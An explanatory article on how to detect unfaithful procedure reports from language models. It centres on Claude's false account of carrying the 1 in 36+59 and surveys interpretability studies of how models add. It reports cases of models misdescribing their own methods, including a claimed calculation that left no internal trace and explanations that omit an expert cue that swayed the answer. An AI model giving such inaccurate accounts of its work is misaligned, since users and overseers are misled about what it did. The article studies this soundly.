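# Catching false procedure reports when the claimed procedure would give the same answer

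## What a false procedure report is, and why a correct answer does not expose it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and also describe how they reached the answer. This description is a procedure report. The method it describes is the claimed procedure, and the computation that produced the answer is the actual procedure. The two can differ even when the answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but researchers had traced a different method inside the network. Carrying the 1 would also have given 95, so checking the sum does not show whether the report is true.

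Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adopts definitions in which an explanation is plausible if it convinces people or resembles human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the decision. The definition of faithfulness needs to be more specific for procedure reports, which are faithful if they match the actual procedure at the level of detail they claim.

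### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from those of the previous layer, mixing in information from earlier positions in the text. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

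A network has the same number of layers however hard the question is. A longer input gives it more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that extra depth comes only from writing a token and reading it back in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the same constraint in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in terms of how information moves. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only through the written text.

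### Reports before the answer and reports after it

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Later forward passes read this text, so it can take part in the computation. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, compares it to an external memory and describes components inside the network that retrieve interim results from the text and carry them forward. The model needs this memory for some problems. He, Fan and colleagues proved that when a task needs more consecutive steps than a fixed stack of layers can supply, replacing the chain with unrelated text reduces accuracy to what a shallow computation could reach. When they erased the chains of open models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

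A chain of thought that the model needs can still be unfaithful. The theorems of He, Fan and colleagues do not require the text to be readable or true, and Korbak and colleagues call chains incomplete representations of the reasoning, since the network can do further work that no token records. Some chains do not contribute to the answer at all. A model may settle an easy question before it writes the first step, then write an argument for its answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls this rationalisation, as opposed to computation.

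An after-the-fact explanation is a model's account of its method, written after giving the answer, so it cannot have contributed to that answer. The model generates it in further forward passes, with the question and the finished answer as input. Those passes can use activations at earlier positions in the text, but they don't necessarily use the ones that determined the answer, and a plausible story based on the answer alone would read just as well.

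In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) placed a sentence before multiple-choice questions stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, always a wrong one. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. While producing these explanations, the models may have ignored the expert's opinion or used it without naming it. Eftekharizadeh's experiments on the models' internals did not settle which.

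### One function, several procedures

A function specifies which output goes with which input, and a procedure is a way of getting from the input to the output. Cognitive scientists treat these as separate levels of description. In LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, the computational level describes the mapping from inputs to outputs, and the algorithmic level describes how a system calculates it.

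There are at least two ways to sum the whole numbers from 1 to n. One procedure keeps a running total that starts at 1, adding 2, then 3, and so on up to n. Another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. For n = 100, the running total gives 5,050 after 99 additions, and the formula gives 100 × 101 ÷ 2 = 5,050 almost at once. The two procedures agree for every n, so they compute the same function. A model that used the formula but reported keeping a running total would give a correct answer and a false report.

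This can be put formally. Let P be the claimed procedure and Q a rival that the model may have used instead, and suppose that P and Q give the same answer on every input in a set D. An examiner picks inputs x₁ to xₖ from D and notes the model's answers y₁ to yₖ. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly these answers favour P over Q:

Λ = [Pr(y₁ | x₁, P) × … × Pr(yₖ | xₖ, P)] ÷ [Pr(y₁ | x₁, Q) × … × Pr(yₖ | xₖ, Q)]

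Each correct answer is equally probable under P and Q, so each factor in the numerator of Λ equals the corresponding factor in the denominator, and Λ = 1 for any k. By Bayes' rule, the odds on P after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ. An examiner who starts at four to one in favour of the report is still at four to one after ten million correct answers.

Correct answers are evidence against procedures that would have got those inputs wrong, such as guessing, but they don't distinguish among procedures that would have got them right. This matters because many existing evaluation methods assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Herrewijnen and colleagues trace to earlier work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. The running total and the formula are a counterexample to the "only if".

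*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to noisy systems and to any experiment, including experiments inside the network. It uses an information distance, which measures how much information each trial gives, on average, for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. If the distance is zero, a rule that asserts a false claim with probability at most α will also assert the claim with probability at most α when it is true, however many trials the examiner runs. If the distance is positive, a rule with the same error limit that always eventually asserts the claim when it is true needs an average number of trials of at least log(1/α) divided by the distance. With α at 5 percent and a distance of 0.1 (in natural-logarithm units), that is at least about 30 trials on average. Repeating an uninformative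 test therefore does not help, and the examiner needs a discriminating test, on which the claimed procedure and its rival would give different results.

### How far two procedures agree

Where to look for such a test depends on how widely P and Q agree. They may agree only on the inputs the examiner tried. Suppose the examiner asks for the sum from 1 to n with n = 10, 100 and 1,000. The correct answers are 55, 5,050 and 500,500, and a model could produce all of them by halving n and writing the result twice. At n = 20 this trick gives 1,010 instead of 210, so a single new input exposes it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes research at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models used surface-level shortcuts to do well on visual analogy puzzles.

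New inputs are a fair test because few tasks are limited to a fixed list of cases. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes this point with a child who seems to solve a puzzle by making two judgements about relations and comparing them. If the child does work that way, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same method should also work on a version of the puzzle with arrows.

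P and Q may instead agree on all inputs when they run without error, but fail differently when an error occurs. Suppose each arithmetic operation has a 1 percent chance of going wrong. The running total to 100 takes 99 operations and contains at least one error about 63 percent of the time, whereas the formula takes three and contains at least one about 3 percent of the time. The wrong answers also differ. A running total that skips 37 ends at 5,013, while forgetting to halve in the formula gives 10,100.

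When the procedures can make errors, even a correct answer is some evidence about which one was used, because it is more probable under the more reliable procedure. In this example, each correct answer at n = 100 multiplies the odds that the running total was used by roughly 0.37 ÷ 0.97, or 0.38. This calculation requires the slip rates, which someone examining a neural network rarely knows. The form of the mistakes and the inputs on which they occur are usually safer evidence than the number of mistakes.

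Two procedures can also make the same errors. A lookup table filled with the outputs of a faulty routine, mistakes included, will reproduce the routine wherever it has an entry. He, Wu and colleagues built a subtler pair from noisy units, with one recurrent network of four units that feed back into one another and one chain in which signals run one way. For every input, both networks give each possible output with the same probability at the moment the experimenter reads it. Trials that set the input and read that output therefore give no evidence about which network is running, even when the output is wrong. Recording a single interior unit brings the expected evidence to odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four.

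Networks can also develop internal differences that nobody designed. In the same work, 30 recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the running result had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Perfect accuracy therefore did not determine how the networks worked internally, although a different number of units does not necessarily mean a different procedure as a person would describe it. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) reaches a parallel conclusion about brains, arguing that researchers can discover their computational architecture only by examining them, not from behavioural benchmarks.

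### Lies, wrong answers and coarse descriptions

A false procedure report need not be a lie, because a model can produce one without intending to mislead. Developers judge a chain of thought by the answer it leads to, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that this objective does not require the self-description to be accurate. A model can therefore give fluent accounts of its method without any mechanism that compares them with its activations. In one such episode, Claude was asked to work out the cosine of a large number and claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no internal trace of it. Anthropic describes this as "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without regard to its truth.

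*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to guess an author's age and later explain their errors. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most influenced by it. The study likewise concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer. A model could still misreport its method on purpose, and showing that a report is false does not establish whether it did.

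The accuracy of the report is also independent of the accuracy of the answer. Suppose a model adds a list of numbers by keeping a running total but skips 37. If it reports that it added the numbers one by one, its answer is wrong but it has described its method faithfully, though it has left out the slip.

A coarse report, which leaves out detail, is harder to judge. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. Given 48 and 18, it gets 12, and then works on 18 and 12. The other version gets the same 12 by subtracting 18 from 48 twice. Every program that follows the subtraction version also follows the remainder version, but a program can follow the remainder version without subtracting repeatedly. So a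 model that subtracts repeatedly and reports taking remainders gives a true report with a detail missing, while a model that finds the remainders another way and reports repeated subtraction gives a false one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. Omitting an influence makes a report incomplete, but the report is false only if it claims to be complete or presents another method as the one that decided the answer.

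### Why the report matters when the answer is right

A true account of the method hardly matters for some uses. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in conversation with Quanta Magazine, cites AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which works well through statistical associations that nobody has spelled out. People can often do without such an account when they can verify each result separately.

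But people also rely on reports for things the answer does not give them, such as predicting what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its whole test on this use, reasoning that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. A user who has seen correct sums for 10, 100 and 1,000, and has read that the model applies the formula, will expect 210 at n = 20. If the model actually halves and repeats, the report has made the user more confident in a wrong prediction.

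Readers also use a procedure report to decide whether someone has made a check. Suppose a model reviews a piece of software, declares it free of a certain fault and reports that it traced every path through the code. The verdict may be correct merely because most software of that type lacks the fault. A reader who believes the report will not trace the paths again, and will probably extend the same trust to the next program, which may have the fault. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue for judging explanations by their practical usefulness, but they make faithfulness a precondition because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

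## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This arithmetic is correct. To compare the model's account with the procedure it actually used, the researchers traced the 95 back through the network with a diagram called an attribution graph.

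### Building an attribution graph

A diagram of the network's own neurons would be hard to read because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, diagrammed a substitute network instead. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. The researchers trained the substitute to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using far more units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these units, called features, stand for something a person can name, such as "ends in 6". The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

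The substitute does not match the original exactly. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms, known as error nodes, to supply whatever it gets wrong. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. On that one prompt, the corrected substitute gives exactly the original's output. Holding the attention fixed, along with some scaling factors, also makes the direct effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t a simple product:

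contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt)

If the contributions to t add up to more than a threshold, t becomes active. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the output token.

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Software prunes it to the nodes that most affect the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role, largely by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, it gives them only a hypothesis about the original. They test it by suppressing or replacing a group of features in the original and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

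### Operand plots

For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the researchers could measure each feature on every possible problem. Labels usually come from looking at texts on which a feature is active, which is more error-prone. They ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for every pair of numbers, and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They then plotted each feature's activity on a grid with one number along each axis, called an operand plot. A feature for "one number is near 57" appears as a band parallel to an axis. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, because the sum is constant along a diagonal. A feature that depends on final digits appears as a regular lattice of dots.

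Ameisen and colleagues used the plots to correct some mistakes. From text samples alone, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A perfect detector for sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, including 27 + 48, but one for a 6 and a 9 would be active on only 200.

There is a mathematical reason for the network to have such specific features. Before the threshold, the input that a feature receives directly from the two numbers is a part that depends on the first plus a part that depends on the second. Write this input as f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). It follows that

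f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly and is active whenever f is positive, where f adds a separate contribution from each number. Then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" in general. Features for particular pairs of digits, called lookup table features, provide the intermediate step the network needs.

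### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the sum's rough size. Features for a number near 57 feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the final digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds the lookup feature for 6 and 9, which feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The two paths combine in the late layers to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of moderate precision, and found that almost no feature represented the complete answer until the very last layers.

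The researchers' interventions support the separation between the final-digit path and the rough estimate. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features in the original model, the whole final-digit path weakened, while the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the "ends in 9" features produced 91, though 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into such coincidences. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the estimate without affecting the final-digit path.

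The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995 from volume 36 and a founding date around 1960. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

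The first graph would be irrelevant to Claude's explanation if the model had used a different method in conversation. It might have combined two paths after the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=" but carried the 1 when a person asked in words. To check, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph for the conversation in which Claude gave its explanation, tracing back from the 95. They found the same set of input, lookup and sum features.

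### The report, clause by clause

Claude's first clause, that it added the ones and got 15, is partly right. The network does handle the final digits separately and combine a 6 with a 9. It looks up the result instead of calculating it, but so do most adults, and nobody would call them untruthful for saying "I added 6 and 9". The clause is inaccurate about the result, because the features on this path represent a sum ending in 5, and the graph has no 15 from which a 1 could be carried.

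No carry appears in the graph. In the school method, the carry from the ones column is added to the tens column, but here the estimate near 92 does not depend on the final-digit path, and it remained when the researchers suppressed that path. This is better evidence against a carry than the answer of 98, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1, so a network using the school method would have kept the 9 in the tens place too.

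The graph also has no tens column in which 3, 5 and 1 are added to make 9. The rough path works with the sizes of the whole numbers, and the 9 appears only when the two paths combine. Claude's "then" wrongly implies that one step followed the other, since the paths run in parallel.

Claude described a specific 1 moving into a column of single digits, and at that level of detail the report is false. One could argue that the carry is present implicitly, since the tens digits alone account for only 80 and an estimate of 92 must already include something from the ones. That would be enough to support a coarser report, such as "I worked out the last digit and the approximate size of the total". Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition and to perform it through separate processes, but this needs separate evidence.

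### What the graphs leave out

These judgements depend on how accurately the graph represents the model's computation. Without the corrections, the largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues built for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. When they made the same changes inside the corrected substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A substitute can therefore reproduce a model's activations but compute them differently.

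Error nodes are a particular problem for negative findings because they have no incoming arrows, so the trace stops there, and nobody can say what they represent. Interventions in the original model support the two paths, but the evidence against a carry is partly that none appears in an incomplete diagram. If the unexplained part contained a carry signal, Claude's report would describe one contributor to the answer and leave out another. The interventions make a carry signal unlikely to be the main route to the answer, but they don't rule one out.

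Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes, so one cannot estimate how often models misreport their methods from the 36 + 59 case.

The original method also left out how attention patterns form. Because the researchers held these patterns fixed, a graph could show that information about the 6 and the 9 had reached the equals sign, but not why the model moved it there. This matters little for a short sum, which has few places to draw information from, but more for a multiple-choice question. On one asking when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and missed how the model had picked the right year.

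*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap. An attention head moves information from one position to another. The score that determines where it takes information from is a sum of products, each pairing a feature at one position with a feature at the other. Listing the largest products shows which features contributed most to the score. In the multiple-choice case, the main contributor was a feature marking the correct answer.

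They later studied a different problem, how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no to "18+5=23?". They expected the model to compute 18+5 and compare the result with 23, but found no clear sign that it did. Features for numbers spaced five apart, active at the 23, interacted with the feature for 5, and one set of attention heads responded to the match. When they changed the 5 to a 6, another set responded to the mismatch. The model therefore appears to check a sum by a different procedure from the one it uses to compute a sum. If a model answered yes and then said it had worked out the sum first, this could be another correct answer with a false report.

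### Other accounts of addition in large models

The idea that language models add by combining rough rules is older than these graphs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models, chiefly Llama3-8B, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a memorised list of answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the arithmetic. The researchers classified 91 percent of these neurons as heuristics, meaning that each responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the probability of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the probability of results between 150 and 180.

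To check that the heuristics mattered, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems that heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The models still solved most of the affected problems, which makes sense if several heuristics support each answer. Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Claude and proposed the name "Graph of Heuristics" because they also saw how the heuristics build on one another. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that read a number such as 226 as one token, and they caution that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

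A later paper, *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, even though these models also read a three-digit number as one token. In the paper's example, a model is computing 347 + 231 = 578. Replacing the activity of its units group with activity from 261 + 512 = 773 changes only the last digit, giving 573. Across 200 such pairs in Llama 3 8B, the intended digit alone changed in 51 percent of cases for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70B version. If a Llama model reported adding the tens, that claim would therefore have better support than Claude's did, although the tens group was the hardest to control.

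Baeumel and colleagues had left sums with carries out of their main experiments. In a follow-up, they replaced the units activity for 7 + 1 with activity for 7 + 5, which should carry a 1 into the tens. The result shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. The units group evidently does not pass on a carry by itself. They infer that the network handles carries elsewhere, but they did not find where.

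*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes addition in Llama-3.1-8B in terms of remainders. The paper identifies 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of one layer's MLP, that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The period-10 group represents the remainder when the sum is divided by 10, which is its last digit, and the period-2 group represents whether the sum is odd or even. For 18 + 4, the groups together indicate 22. Disabling all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while disabling the rest of that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent.

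Llama uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant internal state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. If Llama had reported counting forward month by month, the report would have been false even though February is the right answer.

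These accounts concern closely related Llama models and overlap despite their different names. For example, a neuron that is active when the result is even counts as a heuristic under Nikankin and colleagues' definition. Baeumel and colleagues found such a neuron in their units group, and Feucht and colleagues would assign it a period of 2. Whether a statement such as "I added the tens" is true can therefore depend on which description a researcher adopts. A claim to have carried a 1 depends less on that choice, because none of the three teams located a 1 passing from the ones to the tens.

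### Networks that do carry

Researchers have found carrying in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to add three-digit numbers and matched each step to a part of the network. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column and separates totals below 10 from the rest. Attention in the second layer determines which columns need a carried 1, and the final MLP adds it. With that MLP disabled, the network got the tens digit right 10 percent of the time on sums whose only carry was from the ones to the tens. In the other 90 percent, the digit was exactly 1 too low, so the network had done everything except add the carry. Kruthoff also found suggestive evidence of the same arrangement in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

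Language models normally write an answer from left to right, so, unlike pupils, they must work out the carries before writing the first digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer network handled each digit in a separate stream, with one subtask for the column total and another for the carry. For each digit, it used only nearby columns to the right, so it failed on sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry passes through several columns.

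Networks with two or three layers can solve this. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 of them, and 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. The method they found in the networks gives each column one of three values, depending on the total of its digits. A total of 10 or more always produces a carry, a total of 8 or less never does, and a total of 9 produces one only if the column to its right does. In 445 + 558, the hundreds and the tens both total 9. The ones total 13, so all three columns carry and the answer is 1,003. In the models they examined most closely, an intervention that changed only the deciding carry changed only the digit that depended on it.

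The textbook report would therefore be true of some networks, at least about adding columns and carrying, but it would give the wrong order for those that work from left to right. None of these small networks could give the report, though, because their vocabulary is little more than digits and arithmetic signs.

A general language model can come close to carrying when it writes a sum one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers and could read from its activations both the column total and a continuous quantity they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits total 14 and the ones digits total 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 14 ÷ 10 + 11 ÷ 100 = 1.51. Its whole part, 1, is the carry. They model the mistakes as noise pushing this quantity across a whole number, which leaves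 the digit off by one.

### Predictions that separate the two procedures

Some networks carry and others apparently don't, so a report of carrying needs a test that can tell the two apart. Consider a hypothetical two-path adder that always gets the last digit right and outputs the number ending in that digit that is closest to its estimate of the sum. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the answer is correct. If it is off by more than 5 but less than 15, the answer is exactly 10 too high or too low, whether or not the sum involves a carry. For 36 + 59 = 95, an estimate of 89 gives 85 and an estimate of 101 gives 105. For 32 + 46 = 78, which has no carry, estimates of 72 and 84 give 68 and 88.

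An adder that sometimes drops a carry also gives 85 for 36 + 59. Dropping a carry always makes the answer 10 too low, and it can happen only where a carry is due, so it cannot affect 32 + 46. A network that carries might also add a 1 that is not due, as Wen and colleagues infer that Qwen3-4B sometimes does, and would then give 88 for 32 + 46. The clearest evidence for two paths would be answers of 105 for 36 + 59 and 68 for 32 + 46. The carry is always 0 or 1 when adding two numbers, and those answers would require carries of 2 and −1, respectively.

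Swaps of internal features need the same care. Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with the 9-and-9 feature doesn't separate the procedures, because both pairs produce a carry. Inserting the result of 1 + 2, which produces no carry, would separate them if the network derives its carry from the replaced value. The work on Llama's digit groups shows that we can't assume it does.

| Test | Carry procedure | Two-path procedure |
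|---|---|---|
| Typical error on 36 + 59 | 85, from a dropped carry | 85 or 105, from a poor estimate |
| Typical error on 32 + 46 | None from a dropped carry; 88 if the network adds a carry that is not due | 68 or 88, from a poor estimate |
| Intermediate values for 36 + 59 | Ones total of 15, carry of 1, tens total of 8 before the carry | Final digit 5 and an estimate near 92, with no separate carry |
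| Order of computation | The carry comes before the final tens digit | The estimate and the final digit develop in parallel and combine late |
| Replacing the result of 6 + 9 with that of 1 + 2 inside the network | 83, if the carry depends on the replaced value | 93 |

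## Testing a report by errors and by behaviour on new inputs

The first two tests in the table above use only the model's answers, so anyone who can send it prompts can run them. But they need wrong answers, and current models rarely get a two-digit sum wrong, so an examiner has to look for harder inputs on which the claimed procedure and its alternatives would fail in different places.

### Sums that expose a short lookahead

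Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models writing a sum from left to right look only one column ahead for carries. To write the hundreds digit under their rule, a model adds up the tens digits to get a total t. The columns further right can add a carry of at most m to this, where m is 1 when adding two numbers and 3 when adding four. The carry into the hundreds is then one of two values:

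⌊t ÷ 10⌋ or ⌊(t + m) ÷ 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If the two values agree, the carry is certain; otherwise the rule picks one at random. In 147 + 293, t is 13 and both values are 1, so the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, t is 9 and the values are 0 and 1, so half the time the answer wrongly starts with 3.

Adding two numbers is therefore difficult only when the tens digits total 9. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums to test this on three small open models that write one digit per token. The last three columns show how often each model got the first digit right.

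| Type of sum | Example | One-digit lookahead | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens total not 9 | 231 + 124 | Certain | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | Certain | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | Certain | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | Guess | 77% | 68% | 94% |
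| Tens total 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | Guess | 71% | 75% | 80% |

A model that added from right to left and sometimes forgot a carry would do well on 256 + 142, which has no carries. The three models got the first digit wrong in 20 to 29 percent of sums like this, but in at most 1 percent of those where the tens column produces a carry. If one of them reported adding from right to left and carrying, this pattern would be good evidence against the report.

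The remaining digits of the wrong answers are also informative. A model that starts the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 may give 400, the number starting with 4 that is closest to the correct 398. An unneeded carry would have given 408 or 498. The answer 400 suggests that the model partly relies on an estimate of the total's size, as Claude does.

The lookahead rule is too strict, however. A model that used only the tens column could not tell the last two types of sum apart. It would add a carry equally often in both, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100 percent. For the three models tested, they add up to 148, 143 and 174 percent, so the models must get some information from the units. Baeumel and colleagues also use the rule to set an upper limit on accuracy. Their limit for the first digit of a two-number sum is 97.4 percent, which counts all 19 possible tens totals as equally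 common. With random digits, a total of 9 occurs in one sum in ten, which lowers the limit to 95 percent. Gemma-2-9B achieved 98.8 percent, which is above both limits.

The rule predicts many more failures on sums of several numbers. With four numbers, any tens total ending in 7, 8 or 9 makes the carry into the hundreds uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens total is 28, so the carry could be 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that accuracy on the first digit should fall to 87.8 percent with four numbers, 66.4 percent with eight and 54.0 percent with eleven. On 5,000 sums of each length, the three models' accuracy stayed close to these predictions, falling somewhat below them on the longest sums. Almost any procedure would be less accurate on longer sums, so this decline is weaker evidence than the contrast between types of sum.

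Llama 3 writes up to three digits as one token, so it hardly ever failed on these short two-number sums. With six-digit numbers, it has to write the first half of the answer before the second. The 70-billion-parameter version got the thousands digit right in 79 percent of these sums when there were no carries, 67 percent when the hundreds column produced a carry, and 48 percent when the carry began in the tens and passed through a hundreds column that added up to 9.

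An experiment on Gemma-2-9B supports the rule's main idea. Baeumel and colleagues replaced the activity of the model's tens group during 347 + 231 with its activity during 347 + 482, where the tens column produces a carry. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by about 49.

### Where the errors occur

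The lookahead rule treats an uncertain carry as a guess between two whole numbers. In the noisy quantisation model of Wen and colleagues, the network instead rounds down a noisy estimate of the carry potential Φ described earlier:

estimated carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

Here ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the noise makes the carry wrong with probability

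Pr(error) = Q(δ ÷ σ) + Q((1 − δ) ÷ σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance of a carry that is too low, and the second the chance of one that is too high.

Wen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. Errors were common where Φ was close to a whole number and rare halfway between. A curve with σ of about 0.05 accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the error rate. With that σ, the predicted error rate is about 21 percent at Φ = 1.96 and practically zero at Φ = 1.51. Of 705 wrong digits at one position in the answer, 657 were off by exactly one.

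Qwen3-4B almost never fails when Φ is 1.5, where a model using ordinary column addition should still forget carries. This is better evidence against a report of column addition than the cluster of errors when Φ is near a whole number. Some of a column adder's errors would occur there too, since a slip spreads to the next column only if the total is on the edge of producing another carry. Off-by-one errors alone would not count against the report, because a forgotten carry also produces them.

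The lookahead rule and noisy quantisation also predict different error rates. Suppose that, in a sum of three numbers, the next column totals 9 and every column after it totals 0. Under the lookahead rule, the columns further right could still add as much as 2 to the next column, so the model guesses and is wrong half the time. Under noisy quantisation, Φ is 0.9, which is two standard deviations below 1, so the model is wrong about 2 percent of the time. The two teams studied different models, and each account may be right for the model its team studied.

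This kind of evidence is less clear for longer sums. Wen and colleagues estimate that σ rises to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of nearly 5 percent even at Φ = 1.5, so errors are less concentrated near whole numbers.

Because multiplying two numbers involves adding partial products, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether errors in multiplication follow the same pattern as errors in addition. They used 16,991 multiplications, up to three digits by four, with five small open models. For two-digit multiplications in Qwen3.5-2B, the best noisy-quantisation curve fitted worse than a flat line at the average error rate. This may be because carries are much larger in multiplication. The carry potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99, but stays below 3 when adding three numbers.

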